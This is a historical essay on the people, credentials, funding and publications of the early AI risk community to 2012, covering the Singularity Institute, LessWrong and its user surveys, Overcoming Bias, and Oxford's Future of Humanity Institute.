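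The publication record was improving by the end of the period. Shulman and Bostrom's article on evolutionary evidence about the difficulty of AI appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong published their study of AI predictions in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference. They reported that forecasters tended to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead and that experts seemed no better at it than anyone else. The institute's newsletter now has a warning that an error in the dataset affected the findings. Staff had also written chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic book that Springer published in April 2013.

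There was so little before that for two reasons, according to the staff member in the November 2011 discussion. First, Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the work on Friendly AI, and he had spent the previous several years on his blog posts and a book about rationality. Second, he was reluctant to release anything he thought might help people build general AI. Others at the institute shared this concern, and told Karnofsky that publishing useful innovations could work directly against their mission. Changes of plan had also taken up time, as when Yudkowsky abandoned the Flare programming language.

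Secrecy makes sense for someone with dangerous knowledge, but we'd also expect it from someone with nothing to show, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. A LessWrong reader made much the same complaint in December 2011. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), replied that he couldn't agree more. He said he talked to his colleagues almost non-stop about the need to publish, and that research progress was difficult partly because nobody had yet written up the basics clearly.

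Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors, said its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of AI risk in the first place. In the same exchange, which GiveWell (2011) made public, Karnofsky asked him whether the institute had produced papers or tools that were likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little of its research.

### An autodidact in the textbook

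Yudkowsky is the hardest person to place on the four measures because he scored so differently on each. He had no credentials, and his only position was at an organisation he had co-founded. But by the end of 2009 he had a good salary, a large audience and some recognition from academics, including a citation in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook.

Some of that recognition came through friends. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents a theory of how a mind could be built in layers, from code through sensory modalities, concepts and thoughts to deliberation. Yudkowsky wrote it for a book that Goertzel was co-editing. When the book appeared in 2007, Goertzel was already his colleague or about to become one. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes two chapters by Yudkowsky that Cato Unbound's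 *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists among his main works. There is nothing improper about this, since academics often publish in books edited by people they know, but an invitation from an ally is weaker evidence of standing in a field than acceptance by a journal whose reviewers don't know the author.

The textbook citation is stronger evidence, since neither author worked for the institute. It showed that two leading AI researchers thought students should hear about Friendly AI. But it didn't give Yudkowsky any of the influence over jobs, grants or students that high-status academics have in their field.

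According to the staff member who defended the institute in 2011, Evan Williams, by then a philosophy professor at Purdue University, had named three inspirations for his doctoral dissertation: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's theory of justice and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which he had discussed at the greatest length. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*, as the work of a different person with the same name.

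The same staff member reported that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's work on decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to tell academic decision theorists and philosophers about it. If that's right, Yudkowsky's lack of a degree wasn't the main obstacle to his recognition in philosophy. He could have sent the paper to a journal, since most don't require a doctorate. But an author without graduate training may find it much harder to write the kind of paper reviewers expect.

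In 2011 he told an interviewer that by any real mathematician's standard he had practically no advanced knowledge of mathematics, and that he planned to spend at least a year studying. He thought the main difficulty in his subject was working out which theorems were worth proving, but he admitted that a younger collaborator, Marcello Herreshoff, had once proved in 30 seconds a result that he himself had failed to prove in an hour.

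But Frickel and Gross's proposition should be judged by Yudkowsky's standing around 2002, when he first made his complaint. He was 23 and had a website, a mailing list and a grant from his own charity. His first chapter in an academic book came five years later, and the textbook citation seven years later.

### A research director who disagreed

Goertzel, the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, had the credentials Yudkowsky lacked. He had a doctorate, ran an AI company and had co-edited an academic book. But he did not quite share Yudkowsky's worry about AI, so his job title alone could mislead someone into thinking that a qualified specialist led the institute's research on AI risk.

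Goertzel's work at the institute was limited to directing OpenCog, a project to build general AI, while Yudkowsky worked separately on how to make such a system safe. OpenCog began with software and designs that Goertzel's company, Novamente, had developed between 2001 and 2007. In the summer of 2008, Google's Summer of Code, which pays people to write open-source software, funded 11 interns to work on it. Goertzel stepped down after Emerson left and the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

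Goertzel agreed that the ethics of general AI was important, but he rejected the claim that a system built without a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out humanity. He thought researchers would learn how to make these machines beneficial by building early versions and studying how they behaved. His talk at the 2009 Summit was titled "Pathways to Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence: Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists, and Beyond".

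He complained that mainstream AI researchers had given up on general intelligence and settled for narrow programs. This was almost the opposite of complaining that they were pursuing general intelligence too carelessly. People with either complaint could belong to the same small institute because they shared the unfashionable belief that human-level AI was worth taking seriously.

Goertzel's doctorate is therefore misleading as evidence that the early AI risk community had standing. He belongs in a history of the institute, and he gave Yudkowsky an academic outlet when few other people would have, but it is doubtful at best that he was a core contributor to work on AI risk. The available accounts mention no other doctorates among the institute's research staff.

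### How the institute found its fellows

Most of the lower-paid researchers came through the visiting fellows programme, which started in the summer of 2009, when 15 LessWrong readers moved into a large house in Santa Clara. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited more people to apply. Salamon wanted people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. She didn't ask for a degree, and she listed a history of writing academic papers as one of 14 optional extras, along with extraversion and web design skills.

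Applicants only had to send a short email. Salamon worried more about missing good people than about attracting bad ones, and wrote that the timidity of people who thought they weren't good enough "destroys the world, by failing to save it". The 2010 advertisement, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, likewise told readers not to be intimidated. This encouragement was perhaps wise, since even Muehlhauser had once assumed he wasn't special enough to apply as an unpaid fellow, as he said in his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*.

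A recruit named Mike described how he joined in an interview on Kaj Sotala's blog, xuenay. He was a physics graduate student when Salamon visited Santa Barbara for a LessWrong meetup. She sat down with him the next day and argued that, with billions of lives at stake, a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. He asked his department for a leave of absence, went to Santa Clara for the summer and stayed.

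*Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* also drew a reply from an 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school and wanted to know which skills would make them useful. Most of the first fellows were probably better qualified, since the institute described them as graduate and undergraduate students in subjects related to AI. A student has less to lose than an established scientist by spending a summer on an odd project, and the terms, free housing but no pay, suited people who didn't yet have a family or a career.

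In a comparison that 80,000 Hours quoted, Bostrom said the Singularity Institute could hire people from non-academic backgrounds more easily than his own institute at Oxford and didn't have to deal with a university's bureaucracy. He said the Oxford institute had more influence in academia and produced more papers.

Credentials mattered more for the researchers the institute hoped to hire next, though it valued mathematical talent over degrees. Muehlhauser told 80,000 Hours that the most important recruits would be gold medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad or people who had placed in the top ten in the Putnam, a notoriously difficult contest for North American undergraduates. He described the ideal team as Yudkowsky plus nine young John Conways, referring to the British mathematician.

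This standard was demanding, and arguably better than a doctorate for finding people who can prove theorems. But contest results show that someone can solve problems set by others, usually in a few hours, and the institute needed people who could turn a vague worry about machines into a mathematical problem. It also had trouble attracting such people. A critic in the November 2011 discussion said that years of work on the blogs hadn't produced a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. The staff member replied that growing numbers of very talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, some already taking doctorates in AI, but that there hadn't been much of a team for them to join.

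The institute also appointed research associates, who could contribute without joining the staff. The four announced in December 2012 had stronger formal qualifications than most of its early employees. Herreshoff had a mathematics degree from Stanford and two honourable mentions in the Putnam competition. Mihály Barasz had a master's degree in mathematics and worked at Google, while Benja Fallenstein was studying mathematics in Vienna. Only Bill Hibbard had a doctorate in computer science, and he was already an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

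## The writers and readers of SL4, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Bill Hibbard had argued with the Singularity Institute for more than nine years, on SL4 and in his own writing, before it appointed him a research associate. During that time he held no post at the institute or at Oxford. Other people on the forums also thought a good deal about AI risk while earning their living doing other work, and a count of the institute's staff leaves them out.

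Most people who used the forums wrote little or nothing. Of the 1,195 people who answered a survey of LessWrong users in 2012, 545 (45.6%) only read the site, 356 (29.8%) had commented but never written a post, and 266 (22.3%) had written at least one post. Of those 266, 102 had posted in the main section, where the more polished articles went. The survey's averages therefore mostly describe the audience, and the archives are a better guide to the writers.

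### The SL4 mailing list

New members of SL4 often introduced themselves in a post headed "JOIN", which makes their occupations easier to find. In one of these posts, Wilson (2003) said he had founded NorKen Technologies, a small company specialising in parsing, the analysis of text or code into its grammatical parts. He had read the archives for several years without posting, and Yudkowsky's paper on how to build a mind in layers had renewed his interest. He offered to help anyone building general AI and didn't mention any danger from it. He wrote this in May 2003, after Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the risks, so even then people could join SL4 just because they wanted general AI to be built.

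Ben Goertzel had more conventional standing. He was chief technology officer of Webmind, an AI company, when he praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In 2000 Yudkowsky told another mailing list that the two were trading comments about Friendly AI on SL4. Goertzel expected a superhuman AI to gain intelligence slowly and to go on working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the change would be very fast, or at least that designers should prepare for a fast one.

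Other regulars included Wei Dai, Samantha Atkins, Rolf Nelson and Justin Corwin, who ran AI-box experiments like Yudkowsky's. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also posted. The group was small and had close ties to older transhumanist circles. According to SL4's page about its chat room, a dozen or more people were always there, and many of them also used the chat rooms for extropians (an early transhumanist group) and for people interested in immortality.

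Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, came closest of the posters to Frickel and Gross's high-status complainant. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the institute had overlooked politics. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines and, whatever the researchers wanted, to use them to pursue profit for the corporations and political and military power for the governments. He thought only a strong public movement could get governments to regulate AI in everyone's interest. He also complained that the guidelines left crucial words such as "good" and "valid" undefined, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself.

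In its reply, the institute asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce. By Hibbard's account, most SL4 members wanted no regulation. He compared the institute's contempt for the democratic process to that of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

Hibbard had a computer science doctorate and a university job, but he had little influence over AI as a field because his university work was on software for displaying scientific data. He also had a clear grievance, much of it with the institute, whose members were the people most likely to agree with him that advanced AI was dangerous.

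### Overcoming Bias

Overcoming Bias had academic authors from the start. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts between 20 November and 14 December 2006, the blog's first 25 days. Robin Hanson wrote 24 of them, Hal Finney nine, Yudkowsky five and Peter McCluskey three. Nick Bostrom and Guy Kahane wrote two each, and three others, including Nicholas Shackel, wrote one each. Hanson, Bostrom, Kahane and Shackel were academics, so academics wrote at least 29 of the 48 posts (60%).

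None of the 48 titles mentions AI. The authors wrote about overconfidence, prediction markets, disagreement, the placebo effect and the friendliness of suburbs, so most of them can't be counted as contributors to the discussion of AI risk. Their names gave the blog some respectability, and perhaps helped Yudkowsky when he later wrote about AI there. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, it had a few dozen authors, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In 2012 Hanson wanted time to write a book, so Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and the Singularity Institute's Carl Shulman joined as co-bloggers.

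Finney, the second most frequent author in those first weeks, was a software engineer. The Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *Hal Finney* credits him with some of the earliest code for PGP, a program for encrypting messages, and with the first anonymous remailer, a service that forwards email without revealing the sender. He also received the first Bitcoin transaction. He had a considerable reputation among people who cared about cryptography and privacy, but it gave him no particular authority on AI.

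### Robin Hanson

Hanson is harder to classify because he had a better academic position than anyone else who argued regularly about AI on the blogs, and he disputed much of Yudkowsky's case.

By Hanson's own account, George Mason University gave him tenure in 2005. Two years earlier, the press and some senators had attacked the Policy Analysis Market, his project for forecasting political events by letting people bet on them. Hanson thought this had tipped the tenure decision in his favour, because his colleagues liked that senators had denounced him. He started blogging in November 2006 and became a research associate at Bostrom's institute at about the same time. He wrote that tenure had allowed him to blog and to keep up his varied research, which is the kind of protection Frickel and Gross have in mind.

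Hanson also had some background in AI. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* lists two master's degrees from Chicago, one in physics and one in philosophy, a Caltech doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Google Play's author biography, *Robin Hanson*, describes those nine years as AI research. This is probably fair, since Cato Unbound's *Robin Hanson* includes the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main conferences, among the places where he had published.

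His reputation has grown since then, so recent figures would exaggerate his standing at the time. His university now credits him with 6,735 citations and more than 90 academic publications, while the older biography on Google Play lists 2,800 and 60. Both counts are probably too high for 2006. He was a tenured associate professor with an unusually broad record. He was well established in economics and known to some people in AI, but he wasn't among the leaders of either field.

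In their 2008 debate, Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's view that a single AI could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. He expected progress to come from many projects that copied and traded each other's improvements, which would make it hard for one machine to get so far ahead. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It introduced Hanson by his posts at two universities and Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI".

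Hanson counts as a core contributor because he wrote about AI risk over a sustained period. But he did not share the central complaint that people were about to build a machine that could destroy them and were ignoring the problem. His professorship therefore shows that a respectable academic was willing to discuss the subject at length in public, but not that high-status people had a grievance about how AI researchers treated it.

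Hanson's rank and doctorate didn't settle the argument among readers either. In LessWrong's 2009 survey, 85 of the 114 respondents with an opinion about the Singularity (74.6%) preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's. A majority for Yudkowsky was likely, since he had founded the site.

### LessWrong's authors, and Wei Dai

LessWrong's most popular authors mostly wrote about reasoning. The site's archive for 2012 includes eight posts that scored between 86 and 94 points. Two are by Kaj Sotala, two by Scott Alexander, and one each by Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Wei Dai and the pseudonymous gwern. The posts' subjects include statistical testing, emotions, behavioural economics and logical fallacies. Only Muehlhauser's advertisement for remote researchers at the Singularity Institute and Dai's post are obviously connected with AI.

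LessWrong (2011) has a similar list of posts from the previous December. Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute wrote about when liars prosper, gwern about whether people discount the future the way psychologists think they do, and a user called cousin_it about the limits of arithmetic. Muehlhauser wrote about philosophy that computer scientists could take seriously.

Half of those eight posts from 2012 came from Sotala, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, who were associated with the Singularity Institute. Alexander was a newcomer to the field. According to the EA Forum's short history of the site, he became a regular contributor soon after it began, and he later practised as a psychiatrist. Other authors' careers are harder to trace because so many people used pseudonyms, and a professor who used one would have had to argue without the benefit of the title. Only 213 of the 1,195 respondents in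 2012 (17.8%) said they posted under their real names, though another 256 said their names were easy to find.

Some members were qualified. One had a doctorate in computer science and AI, and had worked as a robot programmer, lecturer, cryptologist, patent examiner and bioinformatics engineer. But doctorates were unusual on the site, and this member's career had been too varied to lead to a senior position in AI.

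Dai contributed more to the theory behind Friendly AI than most people with better credentials. On everything-list, a mailing list he had founded about the idea that all possible universes exist, he once suggested that members describe their backgrounds, as people did on SL4, because he found it hard to tell whether a poster came from an unfamiliar academic field or was "just a crank". Len Wojcik, who replied, had a doctorate in engineering and public policy. Dai was a cryptographic engineer with a bachelor's degree in computer science. He had found several unreported errors in an advanced textbook on algorithmic information theory, and was teaching himself decision theory, quantum mechanics and the foundations of mathematics.

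In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai told the list's members that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong, where he had written a series of posts on decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose) and other subjects. The institute wanted a decision theory for a machine that could rewrite itself, so Dai was working on one of its main problems without being on its staff. His popular post of December 2012 was about "ontological crises", in which an agent learns that the things it cares about don't exist in the form it had thought. An AI might face such a crisis if it acquired a better theory of physics than its designers had, and Dai asked what humans should do when they face one.

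Outside AI, Dai was known for b-money, an early proposal for electronic cash. *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* recounts how Satoshi Nakamoto, then unknown, wrote to him for the details needed to cite it in the Bitcoin white paper. The citation carried little prestige in 2008, when almost nobody had heard of Bitcoin. Dai's recognition at the time, like Finney's, came from a small circle of people interested in cryptography.

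Dai was therefore a core contributor with little standing in any academic field. He had a computer science degree but had taught himself much of what he used on LessWrong. His skilled job didn't depend on what philosophers or AI researchers thought of him, so he could write about strange subjects without risking an academic career.

### Karma

Writers could earn standing on LessWrong itself. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and each author's total was called "karma". Karma was distributed very unequally. Among the 1,078 people who reported theirs in 2012, the mean was also 1,078 points, but the median was 4.5.

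Karma is a form of peer recognition, similar to the credit that scientists give one another in Bourdieu's account. But few of the voters were AI researchers, so a high score meant that an author had impressed an audience made up largely of students and programmers. An AI department would have had no reason to care about karma, and many of the posts that earned it had nothing to do with AI.

The Singularity Institute valued reputation on LessWrong, as Muehlhauser's rapid rise from reader to executive director shows. Success on the site could therefore lead to a salary and some influence over AI risk research, without any university being involved in the decision.

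In June 2026 LessWrong's list ranked Yudkowsky first with 163,110 points, gwern second with 81,987, Dai eighth, Alexander ninth and Muehlhauser fourteenth. These totals include many years of later writing and voting, so it is difficult to say exactly who ranked highest in the period up to 2012.

### Three surveys of LessWrong users

Alexander surveyed LessWrong's users in 2009, 2011 and 2012, with online questionnaires that anyone on the site could fill in. He kept the second survey open for 33 days and the third for 23. The table shows percentages of all respondents, calculated from the counts. Some differ slightly from Alexander's percentages, which contain a few errors. The 2011 counts come from *2011 Survey Results* (2011).

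| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| Median age | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Has a PhD | Not in the summary | 65 (6.0%) | 71 (5.9%) |
| Teaches in academia | Not in the summary | 48 (4.4%) | 54 (4.5%) |
| Works in AI | Not in the summary | 43 (3.9%) | 39 (3.3%) |
| Works in philosophy | Not in the summary | 39 (3.6%) | 36 (3.0%) |
| Student | Not in the summary | 470 (43.1%) | 476 (39.8%) |
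| Thinks unfriendly AI the likeliest catastrophe | Not in the summary | 180 (16.5%) | 160 (13.4%) |

The respondents were well educated for their age, but few had an academic position. Computing was the most common occupation. In 2011, 366 people (33.6%) called themselves computer scientists, though many of them were probably working programmers. The figures for AI are also hard to interpret, because they would include a junior programmer at a start-up as well as the head of a university laboratory.

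Very few people found the site through a university. In the 2011 survey, 196 respondents had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, and one through a class. Of the blogs respondents named, Muehlhauser's Common Sense Atheism was the most common, with 18 mentions.

The low number of PhDs partly reflects the respondents' youth. People usually finish a doctorate in their late twenties or later, and half of those who answered in 2011 were 25 or younger. But PhDs were also uncommon among respondents who weren't students. Excluding the 476 students in 2012 leaves 719 people, of whom only 71 (9.9%) had a PhD, even if none of the students did. The same calculation for 2011 gives 10.5%.

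Many of the students must have gone on to doctorates and good jobs, but, as with Garfinkel, only their status at the time counts.

In late 2011, 65 respondents had PhDs, while no one on the Singularity Institute's staff did. The institute had built an audience that included people with the usual qualification for research but had not persuaded them to join its staff, perhaps because most were in unrelated fields or already had better jobs.

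### How many readers worried about AI

Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2011 unfriendly AI came second with 180 votes, behind an engineered pandemic with 194. In 2012 it came third with 160, behind an engineered pandemic (272) and environmental collapse (171). In both years at least five out of six respondents chose another answer or none, although a leading advocate of AI risk had founded LessWrong.

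This question probably undercounts the people who were worried. Someone could think a pandemic more likely but AI more neglected, or expect dangerous AI only after 2100. The second is plausible, since the median guess for the date of the Singularity in 2011 was 2080. On the other hand, choosing AI from a list took a few seconds, and many of the people who chose it presumably did nothing else about it.

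Donations suggest that few readers went beyond reading. In 2012, 961 people answered a question about their gifts to the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. At least three-quarters had given nothing, but the average was $309 a year, so a small number of people must have given nearly all the money.

In one member's analysis of 822 responses to the 2011 survey, respondents who were more involved in the community were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. The member measured involvement by combining respondents' karma, their time in the community and how much of Yudkowsky's main series of posts they had read. More involved respondents also expected the Singularity sooner and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more likely, but they did not differ in age from the less involved.

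The analysis skipped some of the background questions and did not cover degrees, so the involved members may have been better or worse qualified than the rest. If PhDs were as common among the 180 people who named AI in 2011 as among all respondents, about 11 of them had one. That is a more realistic estimate of the number of worried PhDs in the survey than 65, but nobody has checked the assumption behind it, and it doesn't show whether any of them wrote on the subject.

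The respondents were also volunteers, which could bias the results in either direction. Enthusiasts may have been keener to fill in a long questionnaire, and students may have had more time for it. But Alexander noticed that some people very close to the community hadn't known about the 2012 survey until he told them. Another member had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, more than twice the 622 respondents who had ever commented. Some of those accounts were no longer active, but the survey still missed many of the people who wrote for the site. We can't assume they resembled the respondents.

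### Test scores

Many respondents also reported their IQs. The average was 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011 and 139 in 2012. In 2012, only 382 of the 1,195 respondents (32%) gave a score. A sceptic in 2009 suggested that people were lying about their IQs, just as members of a bodybuilding forum might lie about how much they could lift.

In 2012 Alexander tried to check the figures by asking for scores on the SAT and ACT, the American university admission tests, which implied an average IQ of about 143 or 144. An online IQ test gave an average of 126. He concluded that the true average was probably in the 130s. This may be right for the people who answered, but they chose which scores to report, and people with disappointing results had less reason to report them.

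A high IQ is not standing in Frickel and Gross's sense, because it is neither a credential in a subject nor recognition by others who work in it. Nobody can use it to appoint a colleague or get a paper into a journal. A good SAT score can help a student get into a famous university, and the degree might then give them some standing among academics, but 418 of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 (38.3%) had no degree yet.

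## Philosophers at Oxford and elsewhere

In 2005 Nick Bostrom gained a base at a famous university, which nobody at the Singularity Institute had. James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology, had paid for a new school at Oxford to study the large problems of the 21st century, and the school gave Bostrom three years of funding for the Future of Humanity Institute. When the institute closed in 2024, Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, was still surprised that it had ever started. Sandberg (2024) wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and an obvious discipline, none of which the institute had.

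The institute belonged to Martin's school and the Faculty of Philosophy, and for years it had offices alongside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Its first major project was part of a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. The staff had discussed AI risk for years, but Sandberg wrote that it wasn't a core part of their academic research until Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew too long. That chapter became *Superintelligence*.

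### Bostrom's career to 2012

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Nick Bostrom took a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000, and the philosopher Robert Nozick chose his dissertation for a series of outstanding dissertations. He had also studied physics, mathematical logic and AI, and written a master's thesis in computational neuroscience. He lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002, came to Oxford on a British Academy fellowship in 2003 and became a professor there in 2008. In 2009 he won the Eugene R. Gannon Award. The award goes to one person a year from across philosophy, mathematics, the arts and the natural sciences, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Nick Bostrom*.

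Bostrom's work on AI probably did little to earn him this reputation. He lists 46 journal papers and shorter pieces from 1998 to 2012, and only eight (17%) have titles about AI, superintelligence or artificial minds. Three of those eight came out in 2012. His papers in *Mind*, the *Journal of Philosophy*, *Philosophical Quarterly* and *Ethics*, which are among the most respected journals in philosophy, were about other subjects, such as whether we live in a computer simulation. Before 2012 he published on AI in two futurist journals and some minor philosophy ones. The leading journals may have rejected his AI papers, or he may never have submitted them. A philosopher who read only those journals could have admired his work without knowing that he worried about AI.

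Bostrom was also fairly junior when he began. He published "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in 1998 as a doctoral student, and his main early paper on existential risk in 2002 as a lecturer at Yale. He had good training and a respectable job before he was well known.

### The staff

In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. In a report covering 2008 to 2010, it complained that for half that time the research staff had consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg.

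The table covers the researchers up to 2012. Most of the starting dates come from *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and "unclear" again means that information is missing.

| Person, and dates at the institute | Credentials | Position | Recognition | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, from 2005 | Doctorate in philosophy | Director, and professor from 2008 | Papers in leading philosophy journals, Gannon Award | Budget of about £204,000 in the first year |
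| Anders Sandberg, from 2006 | Doctorate on neural network models of memory | Grant-funded researcher, then fixed-term fellow | Well-cited paper with Bostrom on cognitive enhancement (2009) | European Union grant, then Martin's money |
| Toby Ord, associate by 2010 | Doctorate in philosophy | Junior research fellow at Balliol College | Paper with Bostrom in *Ethics* (2006) | Salary from his college |
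| Rebecca Roache, from 2006 | Doctorate | Fixed-term fellow | Book chapters on the ethics of enhancement | Martin's money |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand, 2006–2008 | Unclear | Fixed-term fellow | Paper with Ord and Sandberg in the *Journal of Risk Research* (2010) | Unclear |
| Nicholas Shackel, from 2006 | Unclear | Fixed-term fellow in theoretical ethics | Unclear | Unclear |
| Eric Mandelbaum, 2010–2011 | Doctorate | Postdoctoral fellow | Papers on the philosophy of mind | Martin's money |
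| Stuart Armstrong, fellow from 2011 | Doctorate in mathematics | Fixed-term fellow in AI safety | Paper with Sandberg and Bostrom in *Minds and Machines* (2012) | Unclear |
| Daniel Dewey, from 2012 | Unclear | Fixed-term fellow in AI safety | Unclear | Unclear |

Of the original staff, Sandberg had the training closest to AI. European Forum Alpbach's *Anders Sandberg* lists his doctorate as computer science, while the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Anders Sandberg* lists it as computational neuroscience, for work on neural network models of human memory. But he had used these networks to study memory, and he came to Oxford to work on human enhancement.

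According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Toby Ord*, Ord studied computer science at Melbourne, then switched to philosophy because he wanted to do good. His doctoral thesis applied consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, to decisions and motives. He founded Giving What We Can, a society devoted to ending poverty in the developing world, and in these years he wrote more about ethics than about AI.

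Some of the others had even less to do with the subject. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Roache* lists her research topics as human enhancement, popular thinking about risk and the role of intuition in philosophy. A LessWrong reader complained that Mandelbaum wrote "ivory-tower" papers, including one on John Locke's answer to whether a blind person who gained sight could recognise shapes by looking at them. Of the people in the table, only Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Dewey clearly count as core contributors on AI risk, and Armstrong and Dewey took up their posts near the end of the period.

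The institute gave staff contracts of two or three years because it could hardly ever dismiss anyone, and Sandberg estimated that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. Its research associates, including Robin Hanson, received no salary from it. Most of the staff therefore had no more job security than any lecturer on a short contract. But the institute had hired them to explore odd ideas, so this work endangered their careers later, when they had to look for another job.

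### Money

Martin's school gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In the year to September 2009, about half of the institute's budget came from the school and half from donors. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011) used a reader's estimate of about £462,000 ($711,000) for the total budget. The Singularity Institute's revenue was $628,000 in 2009. One anonymous donor gave the Oxford institute £161,308, about 35% of its estimated budget, so it depended on that donor almost as much as the Singularity Institute depended on Peter Thiel.

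Researchers cost more at Oxford than at the Singularity Institute. Carl Shulman put the cost of a two-year postdoctoral researcher at about $200,000, including benefits, office space and travel, while the Institute's fellows lived on little more than room and board.

To pay the bills, the Oxford researchers also had to do work they considered less important. Sandberg quoted someone at the institute who said that a shortage of unrestricted money forced them to chase academic grants, which came with less relevant research attached, and who worried that this research might put donors off. Relying on grants was still a problem years later. Open Philanthropy (2017), which funded the institute, described the institute's academic grants as "lumpy and hard to predict" and hoped that reserves would let the institute offer jobs that didn't depend on winning the next grant.

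### What the Oxford name was worth

More than 170 people applied for the post Mandelbaum got in 2010. Between 2008 and 2010 the institute's staff gave 95 invited lectures and conference talks and made about 100 media appearances. Bostrom and Sandberg advised the UK Home Office, the World Economic Forum and an American intelligence research agency, among others. Sotala thought the Singularity Institute had far fewer talks and media appearances, although it had about as much money. The university's name probably explained much of the difference.

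The gap in academic recognition was also wide. The Oxford institute highlighted 22 journal articles from 2008 to 2010, and Sotala found that other publications had cited them 59 times. The Singularity Institute's 15 papers from the same years had been cited once in total. Sotala wasn't sure that the counts meant much so soon after publication. They are also weak evidence of how academics received work on AI, because 39 of the 59 citations were to Bostrom and Sandberg's paper on cognitive enhancement, which had been online in draft since 2006.

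The Oxford institute had less control over its appointments than the Singularity Institute did. Sandberg recalled that hiring a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty was nearly impossible, and that the rules excluded people without a conventional academic background. The institute would therefore have struggled to appoint a senior computer scientist, and presumably could not have hired Yudkowsky. Academics from outside the institute sat on appointment panels, so its researchers also had to write papers that other academics would recognise as research.

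Being part of Oxford also did not give the institute lasting security. The Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising funds and hiring in 2020, then declined to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, who admitted that his history of the institute was not unbiased, blamed much of this on bureaucracy, but he also thought that he and his colleagues had neglected university politics.

### How AI risk got into academic print

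Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal with transhumanist origins. The paper listed many ways humanity might destroy itself or lose its potential, including a badly programmed superintelligence. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, such a machine might turn the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. This complaint, aimed at academics in general, was a grievance in Frickel and Gross's sense.

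The following year the journal *Futures* published Bostrom's "When Machines Outsmart Humans" and organised a symposium around it. The symposium gave him academic critics, whom he answered in "Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously". Futures studies had little influence over philosophy or AI, however.

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Martin Rees, who had earlier placed Kurzweil and Vinge on the visionary fringe, wrote the foreword. Specialists on dangers such as supervolcanoes, comets, pandemics and nuclear weapons wrote many of the 22 chapters. Yudkowsky wrote two. One was about the errors of judgement people make about disasters. In the other, the book's only chapter on AI, he warned readers not to assume that an AI would think like a human. He also distinguished two ways a project could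 fail. Its designers could choose the wrong goal, or they could choose a good one but build a machine that pursued something else.

The book treated AI as a danger of the same kind as nuclear war, and its publication by a leading academic press made concern about AI more respectable. But the editors chose a self-taught writer for the AI chapter, probably because so few AI researchers had written about the question at any length.

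Bostrom's institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, where Yudkowsky spoke. Sandberg considered it a milestone in building an academic community around these risks, though AI was only one of several topics.

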